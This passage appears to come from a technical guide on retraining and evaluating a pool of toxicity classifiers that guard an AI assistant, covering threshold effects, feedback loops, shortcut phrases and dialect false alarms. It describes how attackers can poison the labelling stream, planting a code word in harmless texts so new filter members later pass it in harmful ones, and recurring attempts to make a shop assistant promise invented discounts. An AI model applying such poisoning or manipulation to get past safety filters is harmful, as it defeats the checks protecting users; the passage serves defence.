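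| Civil Comments, after update | 87.8% | 83.3% | 21% |

On Civil Comments, the update caught more toxic comments without adding false alarms. On DynaHate, recall rose from 0.71 to 0.85, but false alarms also rose, from an already unusable 63% to 71%.

The new threshold may explain much of the DynaHate gain. The researchers set the updated model's threshold on DynaHate comments, aiming to catch at least 85% of toxic ones, but kept the original model's threshold, which was chosen on older data. Lowering the original model's threshold would also have caught more toxic comments and flagged more harmless ones, but they didn't test this. The F-measure averaged over both classes barely moved, from 0.533 to 0.534, which fits this explanation. An operator should therefore compare each refreshed pool with the old pool after resetting the old pool's threshold, which takes almost no extra work.

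It is also hard to tell how much the choice of examples helped. An update with 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless, caught 81.7% of toxic comments on DynaHate. The test set was supposed to be the same in every comparison, but the published figures imply that 43% of the test comments were toxic in this one and 55% in the others, so the false-alarm rates are not comparable.

### When retraining makes the filter worse

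The easiest labels to collect are the filter's own decisions, but retraining on them reinforces the filter's confident mistakes. The operator can check for this by testing each candidate on texts that people labelled without seeing the filter's decisions, and looking at the texts the live filter got wrong. A candidate that repeats nearly all the same mistakes has learned to copy the filter.

Attackers can also supply some of the recent material. In the earlier labelling example, the members split on 2,000 of 100,000 outputs a week. An attacker who generates another 2,000 borderline outputs adds only 2% to the traffic but takes up about half of the labels reserved for split votes. Even if people label every output correctly, the attacker's choice of examples can bias new members. The attacker might fill harmless texts with a code word, wait until new members are trained to treat it as harmless,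 and then use it in harmful texts. Sethi and colleagues point to work by Miller and others on attacks against the labelling process. An operator can cap the number of examples from any one account or family of near-copies, and train a test candidate without each large source in turn. If leaving out one source changes how the candidate classifies many archived texts, someone should read that source before its examples go into the pool.

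Even with honest data, five candidates trained on the same month's labels may all learn the same accidental pattern. Markov and colleagues found that their model could classify the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. The operator can count the test texts that all five new members get wrong and compare that with the count for five members admitted in different months. If the new group shares many more errors, its members need more varied examples or different base models.

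Markov and colleagues also looked for the phrases a model relies on by deleting words from training texts one at a time until the model's score fell below 0.8. On average, this reduced a text from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the resulting fragments were unsafe, and the rest exposed faults such as a score that depended partly on full stops. If the fragments for all five new members contain the same harmless phrase, the operator knows to correct the members' reliance on it.

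Replacing members to catch new tricks can make the pool worse at catching old ones. For example, people might try every December to get the shop's assistant to promise invented discounts. Members trained on those attempts and admitted in January would retire in October under the nine-month schedule, two months before the attempts return. Including old examples in each candidate's training set reduces this loss, but the operator still has to test for it. The test requires an archive of harmful texts grouped by type and date, with labels updated whenever the policy changes. Before each replacement, the operator can run the proposed pool on the archive and delay the change if it misses many more texts in any group than the current pool. The operator could then bring back a stored member that did well on that group.

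False alarms on dialects and reclaimed words (insults that a group has adopted for friendly use among its members) can increase for a similar reason. Retraining batches aimed at missed harm contain many hostile texts, and a classifier may learn to treat the ordinary words around the insults as signs of harm. *DriftGuard* cites earlier studies in which abuse classifiers flagged dialect too often. An early version of OpenAI's filter classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. In response, Markov and colleagues generated sentences from templates that a model tended to classify as hateful, filling some with the names of groups and others with objects such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the model's score for ranking hateful text above other text from 0.417 to 0.551 out of 1, but did not remove the bias completely.

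To check for this, the operator needs a set of harmless texts for each dialect or group, labelled by people who know how its members use the words. The operator should compare each month's false-alarm rate with the original pool's rate as well as the previous month's. If the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, a test with 1,000 texts will show only about two more false alarms each time, which looks like chance. After nine months, the rate will have risen from 2% to 3.8%, and the comparison with the original pool will show 38 false alarms instead of 20.
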